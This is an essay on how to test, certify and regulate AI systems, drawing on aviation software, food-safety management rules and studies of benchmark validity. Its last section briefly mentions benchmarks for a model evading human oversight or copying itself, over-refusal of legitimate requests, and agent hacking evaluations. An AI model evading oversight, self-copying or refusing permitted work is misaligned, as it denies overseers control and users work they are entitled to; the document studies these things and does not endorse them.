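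A standard therefore needs a sample size and a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a limit. China's rules for chatbots set a minimum of 1,000 questions and a 90 per cent pass mark, but a service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 91 per cent would still fail a 1,000-question test about one time in eight.

The laboratories could avoid this by sharing one set of cases and one frozen version of the assistant. Their results would then match closely, but agreement on the same 1,000 patients would be weak evidence of how the assistant will perform on the next 1,000. A provider that obtains the cases can also tune its product to them.

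### What an update does to old evidence

If the provider updates the assistant every month and tests each version on 1,000 new cases without a failure, it will have 30,000 passed cases after 30 months, but only 1,000 for each version. Whether the provider may add the results together depends on how much the versions differ.

Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for ordinary bug fixes. Most statistical models of debugging assume that a fix works, but a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the damage it does. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the corrected program for a long time without trouble. Even successful fixes bring less and less benefit, because testers tend to find the faults that cause errors most often first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Retraining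 an AI model usually has wider effects than a bug fix, since it can change answers on cases the provider never meant to touch.

Evidence from the old version still helps limit how often the new one could fail. Whenever the new version fails on a case, either the old version also failed on it or the two gave different answers, so the new failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the rate at which the versions disagree. If they agree on 1,000 cases, the rate of disagreement could still be 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times an earlier bound of 1 in 10,000. But a computer can run both versions on 100,000 old records and send doctors only those where the recommendations differ. This is a strong check, provided that the old records still resemble the patients now arriving.

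### Why aviation stopped asking for a failure rate

Aviation regulators ran into the limits of testing decades ago. American guidance treats about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours as an acceptable rate. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, shows where such a figure could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the fleet should expect none of them, each failure can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour.

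In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and asked how long a laboratory should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
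|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They then considered two ways around this problem. One was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as bugs are removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input had dropped below 0.1 per cent by the time testers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

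The other was redundancy. Three teams each write a version of a program, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are unrelated, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But it is hard to show that the failures are unrelated. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

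The same thing would happen to a hospital that used a second AI model to check the triage assistant. Suppose the second model has the same failure rates as the first on both easy and hard cases, and a patient goes to the waiting room only if both models agree. Both would miss about 1 urgent patient in 4,000, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated, because hard cases are hard for both. Multiplying their average failure rates would wrongly give about 1 in 29,000. One model alone misses about 1 in 170, so adding the second is still a large improvement, but it would probably be a smaller one if the models were trained on similar data.

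These results concern extreme reliability, but many AI systems need much less. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second, while a triage assistant handles one patient at a time. Butler and Finelli found that slow systems are much easier to test if a laboratory can run the cases faster than real time. A hospital could therefore realistically test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 with considerable effort. Its main expense would be determining the correct answer for each case.

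Aviation's software guidance, by contrast, sets no error rate. The committee that wrote it looked for numerical requirements but concluded, in a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, that no existing technique could estimate the chance of remaining software errors reliably enough for certification. Developers instead provide evidence of how they built the software, such as reviews, tests, and links from each requirement to the code that implements it. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, lists 66 development objectives. Software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) must meet all of them, and software at Level D must meet 28.

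Some industries have kept using numbers to assess software reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing even at its highest safety level, while acknowledging that the method can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), a British defence research paper, considers standards highly unlikely to require reliability figures because the methods do not suit every program, but it finds the methods valuable for managing risk where they do.

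Aviation software has a good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error, though flight-control software later played a part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It is unclear how much of this record is due to the guidance, since Rushby also points to thorough accident investigation, slow technical change and experienced companies. A good development record is also limited evidence on its own that the next product will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that when a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer with no other grounds for confidence should still see about a one-in-twelve chance that the next one falls short.

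It is also puzzling that more evidence of correct development should justify a lower failure rate. Rushby, building on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, resolves this by asking how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning it would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. The chance of failure is then at most the chance that the software is imperfect, multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and test to keep its chance of failure small, while aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail and rely on development evidence to keep the chance of imperfection small.

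A triage assistant cannot take the aviation route, because everyone knows in advance that the assistant is imperfect. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a sorting program, where a wrong answer points to a bug, with an AI system, which developers judge by the proportion of its decisions that are correct. Good development can still improve the assistant, but the provider has to test it to establish how often it errs.

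SAE International and EUROCAE, which set aviation standards, have kept their first standard for machine learning narrow. The draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any function above assurance level C, so a model could not perform a task whose failure might be catastrophic. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, caution is needed partly because written requirements may not fully describe how a trained model behaves, and because the model can be sensitive to its operating context and to updates.

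Restricting what a product may do is one way to govern it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable, and they cite British nuclear guidance that never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. In the hospital, a short conventional program could send anyone with dangerously low blood oxygen to immediate care, whatever the assistant recommends. Engineers can check such a program almost completely. It protects only patients whose blood oxygen reveals the danger, but for them the assistant's failure rate matters much less.

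### A proposal for systems that vary

Bisconti and Galisai accept that, for many AI systems, nobody can explain the inner workings well enough to prove that the systems are safe. They propose combining tests, statistics and structured argument. They first redefine reproducibility as stable measurements rather than identical output, because the assistant may word its advice differently each time it runs, and requiring identical wording would fail a good product.

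For the triage assistant, a laboratory would first fix the software version and the random seed and measure the miss rate, perhaps 0.6 per cent. It would then repeat the test with other seeds, on other hardware, and with misspelt or reordered notes. The miss rate is stable if it stays between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, even though the wording changes every time, but not if misspelt drug names push it to 3 per cent. The standard would prescribe the variations and require laboratories to report the spread. Providers would supply a packaged test environment so that outsiders could rerun the tests.

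Sectoral standards would then set the limits for these shared tests. Bisconti and Galisai use triage as their example. A clinical document would set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients the tool catches) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly lets wait) for a given range of prevalence (the share of arrivals who are urgent). It would also require the tool's stated confidence to match its actual success rate across demographic groups. A railway document could apply the same tests with different limits.

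This division of labour resolves only some of the difficulties above. Two hospitals with the same prevalence can have very different shares of hard cases, so the clinical document would have to specify that share too. Somebody also has to write such a document, and nobody has yet written one for recruitment. Where no limit is known, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages to larger and larger groups of users, while monitoring for early signs of harm. This reduces the damage from a wrong guess, but the provider still needs to know what counts as harm.

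The proposal relies heavily on logs once a system is released. For safety-related functions, the logs should record inputs, outputs, the model version and any actions taken through other software, in a form that reveals tampering. The provider must also write down in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. Without such a rule, the people who decide whether an update is "significant" would also have to pay for the new tests. American medical-device regulators already approve some plans of this kind before a product changes.

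### A short assurance case

The last part of the proposal is an assurance case, a structured argument that connects claims to evidence and states the residual risk. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* lists five parts a good assurance case needs: claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. The table adds a rebuttal, which is a reason the claim might be false, and a response to that rebuttal.

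| Part | Triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 sends fewer than 1% of adults who need immediate care to the waiting room |
| Context | One named hospital; nurses see every recommendation and can overrule it |
| Evidence | 18 misses in 3,000 urgent cases, drawn at random from last year's records |
| Argument | The measured rate is 0.6%, and its 95% upper bound is about 0.9% |
| Assumption | About 10% of urgent cases remain of the hard kind |
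| Rebuttal | If that share reached 40%, the miss rate would be about 2% |
| Response | The logs track the share; the provider tests again if it passes 15% or the model changes |

The claim is deliberately limited to a specific version, hospital and group of patients, and does not cover children. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to specify which properties and conditions it covers.

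The trigger is based on the earlier figures, so an inspector who disagrees with it can say exactly which number to change. At the failure rates measured on easy and hard cases, the overall rate would pass 1 per cent when hard cases made up about 18 per cent of the total. A trigger at 15 per cent gives the provider some warning, but not much, because the rates are estimates.

Holloway also describes a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the main one. In this example, it might explain that the development team never saw the 3,000 records and that two doctors independently judged each case. He used this distinction to look for the argument implicit in DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the aviation guidance. Of its 71 objectives for the most critical software, he initially sorted 21 into the main argument that the software is correct and 36 into the confidence argument, and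 treated 14 as context. So about half of the objectives give reasons to believe that the software is correct but don't bear directly on whether it is.

DO-178C mostly omits the reasoning behind its rules, which causes practical problems. Rushby gives the example of a demanding rule on how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Its obvious benefit is thorough testing, but it also forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement accounts for. A company that replaced the rule with another way of testing thoroughly might lose the other two benefits without noticing. An explicit engineering case would make that loss easier to spot, which matters for AI because developers will want to replace test methods often.

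### A stable measurement of the wrong thing

A measurement can be stable without being valid. Suppose the provider labels past patients as urgent or not based on what triage nurses decided at the time. If those nurses regularly underestimated heart attacks in women, the assistant can score well by repeating their mistake. Every laboratory will confirm the score, on any hardware and with any spelling, because they all use answers that contain the nurses' error.

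Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements, which engineers implemented correctly, rather than from faulty programming. An AI system's test set plays much the same role as a written requirement, so checking the system more carefully against the test set would not reveal errors in the test set itself.

Bisconti and Galisai can reply that they never treat stability as sufficient. Their scheme separates verification, which concerns the product, from validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. In the hospital, validation could mean checking what happened to patients over the next two days, whatever the nurse had decided. The provider would then find the missed heart attacks. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), a paper on software safety standards, argues more broadly that only testing can check our understanding of the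 real world, including of the people who operate the system.

This is a good reply for triage, although the outcomes still need careful interpretation. A patient whom the assistant correctly marked as urgent may recover because of prompt treatment, and the records will then make the warning look unnecessary. In other fields the outcome may never be observed. An employer does not find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so the provider of a hiring tool has much less to validate against. A standard can require the provider to justify its choice of measure and look for contrary evidence, but someone who knows the field still has to judge the justification and the evidence.

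### A case written to fit the decision

Another weakness of assurance cases is that the company that wants to sell the product usually writes them. It can decide to release the product and then look for an argument to justify that decision. Without writing anything false, it might choose the test on which the assistant did best, set the limit at 1 per cent after seeing that the upper bound was 0.9, or list only the rebuttals it can answer.

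After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found, in Rushby's summary, that its safety case was worthless. More generally, Rushby warns that while a standard draws on the experience of many engineers who argued over its contents, a single safety case may reflect only the judgment of the people who wrote it. This is especially risky when the methods are new. Some AI companies now write safety cases for their own models, which puts them in this position.

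Mathematics cannot remove judgement from an engineering case. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people usually combine test results, development records and past experience informally and unconvincingly. Formal methods for combining this evidence exist, but in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important because an engineer can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. A provider that wants a particular result can skew those judgements without falsifying any data.

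The best defence is to limit what the author can choose afterwards. A standard could require the provider to register the claim, the limit, the sample and the re-test triggers before testing begins, and to report every test it ran. It could also let an independent reviewer add rebuttals that the provider must answer in writing. Bisconti and Galisai already call for adversarial testers who are organisationally independent of the developers, and for preset rules for re-evaluation. They don't say who would approve those rules. An outside body would be safer, because a provider could set its own trigger too high.

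None of this would stop a determined company from fooling a weak reviewer, but it is better than the usual alternative, in which the company decides to release without disclosing its reasoning. Suppose hard cases in the hospital exceed 15 per cent, the threshold for retesting, and the provider quietly raises the threshold to 25 per cent instead of testing again. If the original case is on file, an inspector can compare the two versions and ask why the threshold changed.

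## Management standards in theory and in other industries

An inspector who asks why a provider raised its own retesting threshold is checking how the company manages itself. Most of the European AI standards written so far rely on this kind of check, which other industries have used for longer. Since about 1990, American regulators have required food processors, chemical plants and heavy users of toxic substances to find and control their own risks, and researchers have had time to study the results.

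### Three places to intervene

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A technology rule specifies which equipment or methods the company must use. A performance rule sets a result, such as the 250 g limit for bicycle helmets, and lets the company choose the method. A management rule requires the company to look for hazards, plan how to control them, train its staff and correct its mistakes.

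American meat plants have worked since the late 1990s under a management rule called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant draws a flow chart of its production and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, then monitors the limit, corrects any breach and keeps records. Regulators publish examples of hazards and responses but let the plant choose its limits, much as the European draft on AI risk management lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable.

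The case for such rules depends on what each alternative would cost the government. If officials can measure results cheaply, a performance rule is usually best, because companies will look for the least expensive way to comply. If companies are similar and their technology is stable, officials can find one good method and require it everywhere. Meat processing met neither condition. Inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses, and perishable meat sometimes had to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrived. The plants also differed too much for officials to prescribe one method.

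A company knows its own equipment, staff and suppliers better than the government does. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the government can use this knowledge by requiring the company to analyse its risks and act on the analysis. But most of the difficulty with management rules arises because knowing about a risk does not give a company a reason to reduce it.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

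Suppose a company that sells recruitment software is considering a thorough check for discrimination that costs €50,000. The check has a 10 per cent chance of revealing an improvement worth €1 million to the company, and otherwise will reveal nothing. The expected gain is €100,000, so the company would run the check even if no law required it.

If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the check reveals a fault that costs €2 million to repair, and an authority would force the company to repair it, the expected gain of €100,000 becomes an expected loss of €100,000, before the cost of the check. The company is then better off not checking. The figures for the gain and the forced repair follow an example by Coglianese and Lazer, who warn that a duty to act on findings can discourage a company from looking for them.

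In their notation, C is the cost of planning, E(M) is the payoff the company expects from carrying out its plan, and P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning. The company plans if

E(M) − C > −P₁.

Here the left side is −€150,000, so the expected penalty must be more than €150,000. If the authority catches one offender in twenty, the fine has to exceed €3 million. A company that has found the fault then compares the cost of repair with the expected penalty for leaving it alone, which must exceed €2 million. What the authority needs to enforce depends on which of these steps the company would take anyway:

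| Does planning pay, as far as the company can tell? | Does acting on the plan pay? | What the authority must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Action |
| No | No | Planning and action |

Massachusetts adopted the approach in the second row in 1989. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act requires companies to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it, but not to carry it out. The idea was that managers would find savings they had never looked for. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

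Coglianese and Lazer think the last row is probably the most common. Discrimination by recruitment software seems likely to belong there, since the rejected applicant bears the harm and the company pays for the repair. In such cases, enforcement requires officials who can tell a serious analysis from a superficial one, and few can. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could mostly judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take them up to five more years.

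### The argument applied to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A fixed rule, which they compare to a guardrail, requires the regulator to know in advance where the technology will go, and they doubt that any regulator can. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, and developers keep changing them, so a uniform design rule would fit few of them. Uniform performance tests are also a problem, because harmful outputs may be too numerous or too hard to define.

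Coglianese and Crum give a ban on using race as a variable as an example of a fixed rule that fails. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban could stop its developer from detecting this. They propose that the regulator require the company to anticipate such failures, test for them, monitor the system in use and keep a person responsible throughout, which is the "leash" of their title. They regard Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, on risk management, as a rule of this type.

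They leave room for performance tests where the task is narrow. A car's braking system should pass the usual braking test whether or not it contains AI. A regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis line information when someone asks for instructions on self-harm. Many of the AI Act's high-risk uses are also fairly narrow, so a standards committee could probably write performance tests for some of them and would then have less reason to rely on management rules.

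The argument is also weaker for AI than for food. A meat processor knows what Salmonella is and roughly what kills it. Its advantage over the inspector is local knowledge of a problem that science understands. A language model's developer has better access than any official to the training data, the logs and the model itself, but often can't explain why the model behaves as it does. Requiring the developer to plan will bring out what it knows, which may be much less than a food company knows about its production line.

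Coglianese and Crum think management rules are most useful where harms are poorly defined, because the rules push companies to define the harms and search for them. This is plausible for harms a company could find with some effort, such as a gap in error rates between men and women, but less convincing for harms that nobody yet knows how to detect. Coglianese and Lazer had already noticed the general problem that whatever makes results hard to measure also tends to make good management hard to recognise.

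Coglianese and Crum also accept that companies may "go through the motions", producing the required documents without changing anything, and they call for audits by regulators or third parties. But their claim that management rules reduce risk relies largely on studies of pollution and food safety, and they cite no comparable study of AI.

### Food, chemicals and pollution

Early compliance with food safety rules was poor. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly under 1 per cent of those it inspected. It found significant violations in 44 of them and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. Most fish processors, which a different agency regulated, still had plans that failed to comply three years after their rule took effect.

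Yet the food seems to have become safer. Salmonella in the department's samples fell by about 10 to 60 per cent from the earlier baseline, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from seven bacteria tracked by US health authorities fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. Someone who read only the compliance reviews would have judged the programme a failure, even though the Salmonella counts alone pointed to success.

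Neither group of figures includes a comparison with similar plants outside the programme, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the improvement. The department had set limits on Salmonella and E. coli alongside the management rule, which makes it hard to tell which of the two caused the improvement.

Figures from the chemical industry have the same weakness. Damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the federal rule requiring plants to manage the risk of accidents dates only from 1992, and its environmental counterpart from 1996. Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent between 1990 and 1999. This was better than the national average, but so were the results in many other New England states, including states without a comparable law.

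A better design compares how much plants changed in states with a planning law and in states without one. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made this comparison for just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals during the 1990s. Plants under those laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change production to create less pollution.

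This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a recession or a new federal rule would tend to affect plants in both groups of states and so would not by itself produce the difference. Some doubt remains because the states chose whether to legislate. A state whose voters cared more about pollution might have passed a planning law and also put pressure on its factories in other ways.

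Bennear relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their own releases. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well officials can verify them. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, since a kilogram of a mild irritant counts as much as a kilogram of a carcinogen. Still, the register covered plants in every state and used the same units, whether or not the state had a planning law.

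Few policies get even this much scrutiny. Coglianese and Bennear (2005) observe in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies* that for most environmental policies, nobody has a solid answer about whether they work.

### Why certified companies are hard to compare

The state laws were compulsory, but management standards such as ISO 14001, on environmental management, are usually voluntary, and the companies that adopt them are not a random sample. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, give the example of a plant owned by the timber company Louisiana Pacific. After it adopted an environmental management system, the plant found a way to recycle its wood chips, which reduced waste and saved money. But the company had introduced the system after the US Environmental Protection Agency took it to court over unlawful air pollution. The lawsuit could have caused both the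 new system and the better behaviour.

Selection can bias the comparison in either direction. If well-run companies seek certificates because they are easy for them to get, certified companies will look good even when the standard achieves nothing. If companies seek certificates after an accident or a prosecution, they may look worse than their competitors even when the standard is helping them. Coglianese and Nash are particularly concerned that managers' commitment could produce both a certificate and cleaner air. A law that requires companies to adopt the system can't make their managers care about it, so a study of enthusiastic volunteers may greatly overstate what a compulsory standard would do.

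The research they review is mixed but mostly favourable. American facilities certified to ISO 14001 tended to reduce harmful air emissions by more than uncertified ones, but car assembly plants with environmental management systems performed no better than those without. In Britain, facilities with such systems kept better records and trained their workers better, so an auditor checking records and training would have rated them well, but they had just as many accidents and enforcement actions as similar facilities.

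Later researchers dealt with selection more carefully. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) covers nearly 1,000 Californian companies, pairing those that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so this doesn't mean it failed, but it suggests that a quality system can be good for business without doing much for the people a safety law is meant to protect.

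Results are more encouraging for a standard aimed directly at safety. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used official injury data to compare American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard, with uncertified ones. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries. After allowing for this selection problem, the paper still found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth.

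Such an average includes companies that get certified without changing how they work. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared facilities that all held ISO 14001 certificates. Those that used the standard in their daily work had better environmental performance than those that largely did not. Certification therefore did not reliably show that a facility was following the standard.

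Auditors ought to catch the second group, but the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Coglianese and Lazer therefore expect certifiers to be at least marginally more lenient than government inspectors. The authority then has to supervise the auditor as well as the company. When a company breaks the rules, officials must also work out whether the auditor should have noticed.

### The PIP breast implants

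Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved design. The implants ruptured more often than comparable products. Throughout this time PIP held a valid certificate for its quality system from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body.

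TÜV Rheinland had examined the design file and audited the quality system. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They did not have any implants tested or examine the company's business records, which could have shown how little approved gel it was buying. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after reports of ruptures increased. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

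A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, while the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

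The PIP case shows how much a product can differ from its paperwork when nobody examines the product, though one deliberate fraud doesn't show that quality systems usually fail. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation addressed this gap by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the manufacturer's products.

Half of this remedy is easy to copy for AI. A provider that submits one model for assessment and quietly sells another is doing what PIP did, and an auditor with access to the provider's servers can detect the switch without any accepted method for evaluating AI, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. The other half is harder because laboratories could compare PIP's silicone with a gel whose properties they already knew, but for many AI systems nobody has agreed what an acceptable product looks like. Matching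 fingerprints would show that customers were getting the model the auditor had seen, but not that the model was safe.

### What to count for AI

The better studies all measured outcomes that could be counted, such as kilograms released or workers injured. The people who supplied the numbers were often not the ones who wrote the management plans, and the numbers also existed for companies outside the scheme. AI has countable outcomes in some fields. A hospital can count the urgent patients whom a triage tool sent to the waiting room, and an employer can count the men and women whom a ranking program shortlisted. The hospital's count is close to a measure of the harm itself, but the employer's needs more careful interpretation because a difference in shortlisting may partly reflect a difference in who applied.

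Management rules are much harder to judge for general chatbots. Coglianese and Crum propose mandatory central reporting of AI incidents, citing the US aviation regulator's anonymous reporting system and a private register of AI incidents as models. Such reports are useful for finding problems, but they are a poor basis for judging a management rule because a company that starts looking seriously for harm will report more of it. Researchers would also need to know how many people used each system and for what, because a rise in incidents might only reflect a rise in users.

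The rarest and worst harms may never provide enough cases to show whether rules are working. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) describes how the offshore oil industry came under management rules. After 167 workers died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, Britain required operators to write a safety case for each installation. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the United States made a similar system mandatory, with independent audits and a right for any employee to stop dangerous work. Such disasters are so infrequent that a decade without one is only weak evidence that the rules are working. Regulators have to rely largely on lesser events, such as leaks and equipment failures, and on an engineering account of how these lead to a disaster. For AI, both the list of lesser events and the account of how they lead to disaster are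 still incomplete.

Europe could still learn a good deal from its own rules if authorities start collecting figures such as shortlisting rates or missed diagnoses before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin to apply. Researchers could then compare the change in those figures with the change for similar systems outside the EU. Bennear could make a similar comparison because the federal register recorded releases in states with and without planning laws. Without the earlier figures, researchers will have to compare companies that chose to follow a standard with companies that did not, which brings back the selection problem.

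Authorities can judge part of a management system even when there is no outcome to count. They can check whether a company follows its procedures, and they could test whether those procedures find faults. For example, an authority might give several providers copies of a recruitment model in which it has planted a known bias, and see whose checks detect it. Because the authority knows what the fault is, it doesn't need a general method for measuring fairness. The test would identify companies that follow their procedures without finding faults, at least for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. It could not show whether applicants are treated more fairly than before the standard existed, because that requires tracking what happens to the applicants.

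## Controlled studies of AI evaluation methods

An authority can check a provider's tests by planting a known bias in a recruitment model and seeing whether the tests detect it. Researchers have begun to examine AI evaluation methods with a similar aim. They have studied whether benchmarks measure the properties they are named after, how much scores vary when nothing important has changed, and whether different laboratories get the same result.

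### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading research conferences, searched the titles and abstracts for relevant terms, and had an AI model screen the 2,189 papers that matched. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

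Of the papers, 78 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are open to dispute. People who disagree about what counts as harm, for example, will also disagree about which answers deserve a good score for "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get, which can distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a maths contest that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on its questions does not predict how a model handles awkward numbers.

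Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results. In the rest, readers cannot easily tell whether a difference is real or due to chance.

These figures describe how researchers design and report benchmarks, so they don't directly show how many scores are misleading. They are also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

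Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Benchmarks of ability mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. For bias and for refusal of harmful requests, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative, so a model could rank near the top on one bias test and near the bottom on another.

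Benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another AI model, tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different things. In the statistical analysis, format had about twice the weight of subject.

BBQ, a widely used bias test, may partly measure reasoning ability. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Yet companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a new model.

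Bias may have several parts, so weak correlation between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. A test for insults and a test for unfair loan decisions could both be sound and still rank models differently. But weak correlation is a serious problem for a standard that only asks for "a recognised bias benchmark", since the provider could choose the one on which its model does best.

Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests for over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests. The two kinds of test therefore detect a real trade-off, which supports the decision of China's standards committee to set limits on both.

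### What the popular benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can be sound and still not measure any of the risks the law covers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The researchers validated the sorting on a sample of 597 questions labelled by experts.

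On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present falsehoods as fact, and 31.2 per cent concerned reliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

This study is narrower than its number of questions suggests. The questions come from only six benchmarks, two of which supply nearly nine-tenths of the total, and the researchers left out coding tests. None of the six was designed to detect a loss of control, so the study's result of zero for that risk is not very surprising. Some later writers have wrongly extended this result to every public benchmark, although specialised tests of hacking and autonomy exist. The study shows that a provider cannot demonstrate compliance with the code by quoting a handful of popular general benchmarks.

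The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) groups existing safety benchmarks under the code's four systemic risks. It then runs each question in its original form, in reworded versions and in scenarios where the model acts as an agent.

### How far a score moves

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by nine government AI institutes and offices. In one part, British, European and Australian testers gave two AI agents 79 hacking puzzles and ten attempts at each.

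One agent solved 39 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did so on 45, more than half the set. Running each puzzle once would have shown little about what the agents could do on any particular puzzle. The average over all the puzzles was steadier, and attempts beyond the fifth did little to reduce its uncertainty.

A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one agent's average score by about 39 per cent, but the other agent's score hardly changed, probably because the testers had limited its randomness in other ways. The closing summary mistakenly swaps the two agents. Changing the instructions moved scores by up to about six percentage points on these puzzles, though the overall statistical analysis found no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference.

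The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better agent solved about 68 per cent of these puzzles but only about 10 per cent of the tasks in a harder hacking benchmark. Either figure could therefore be given as a correct measure of how good the agent is at hacking.

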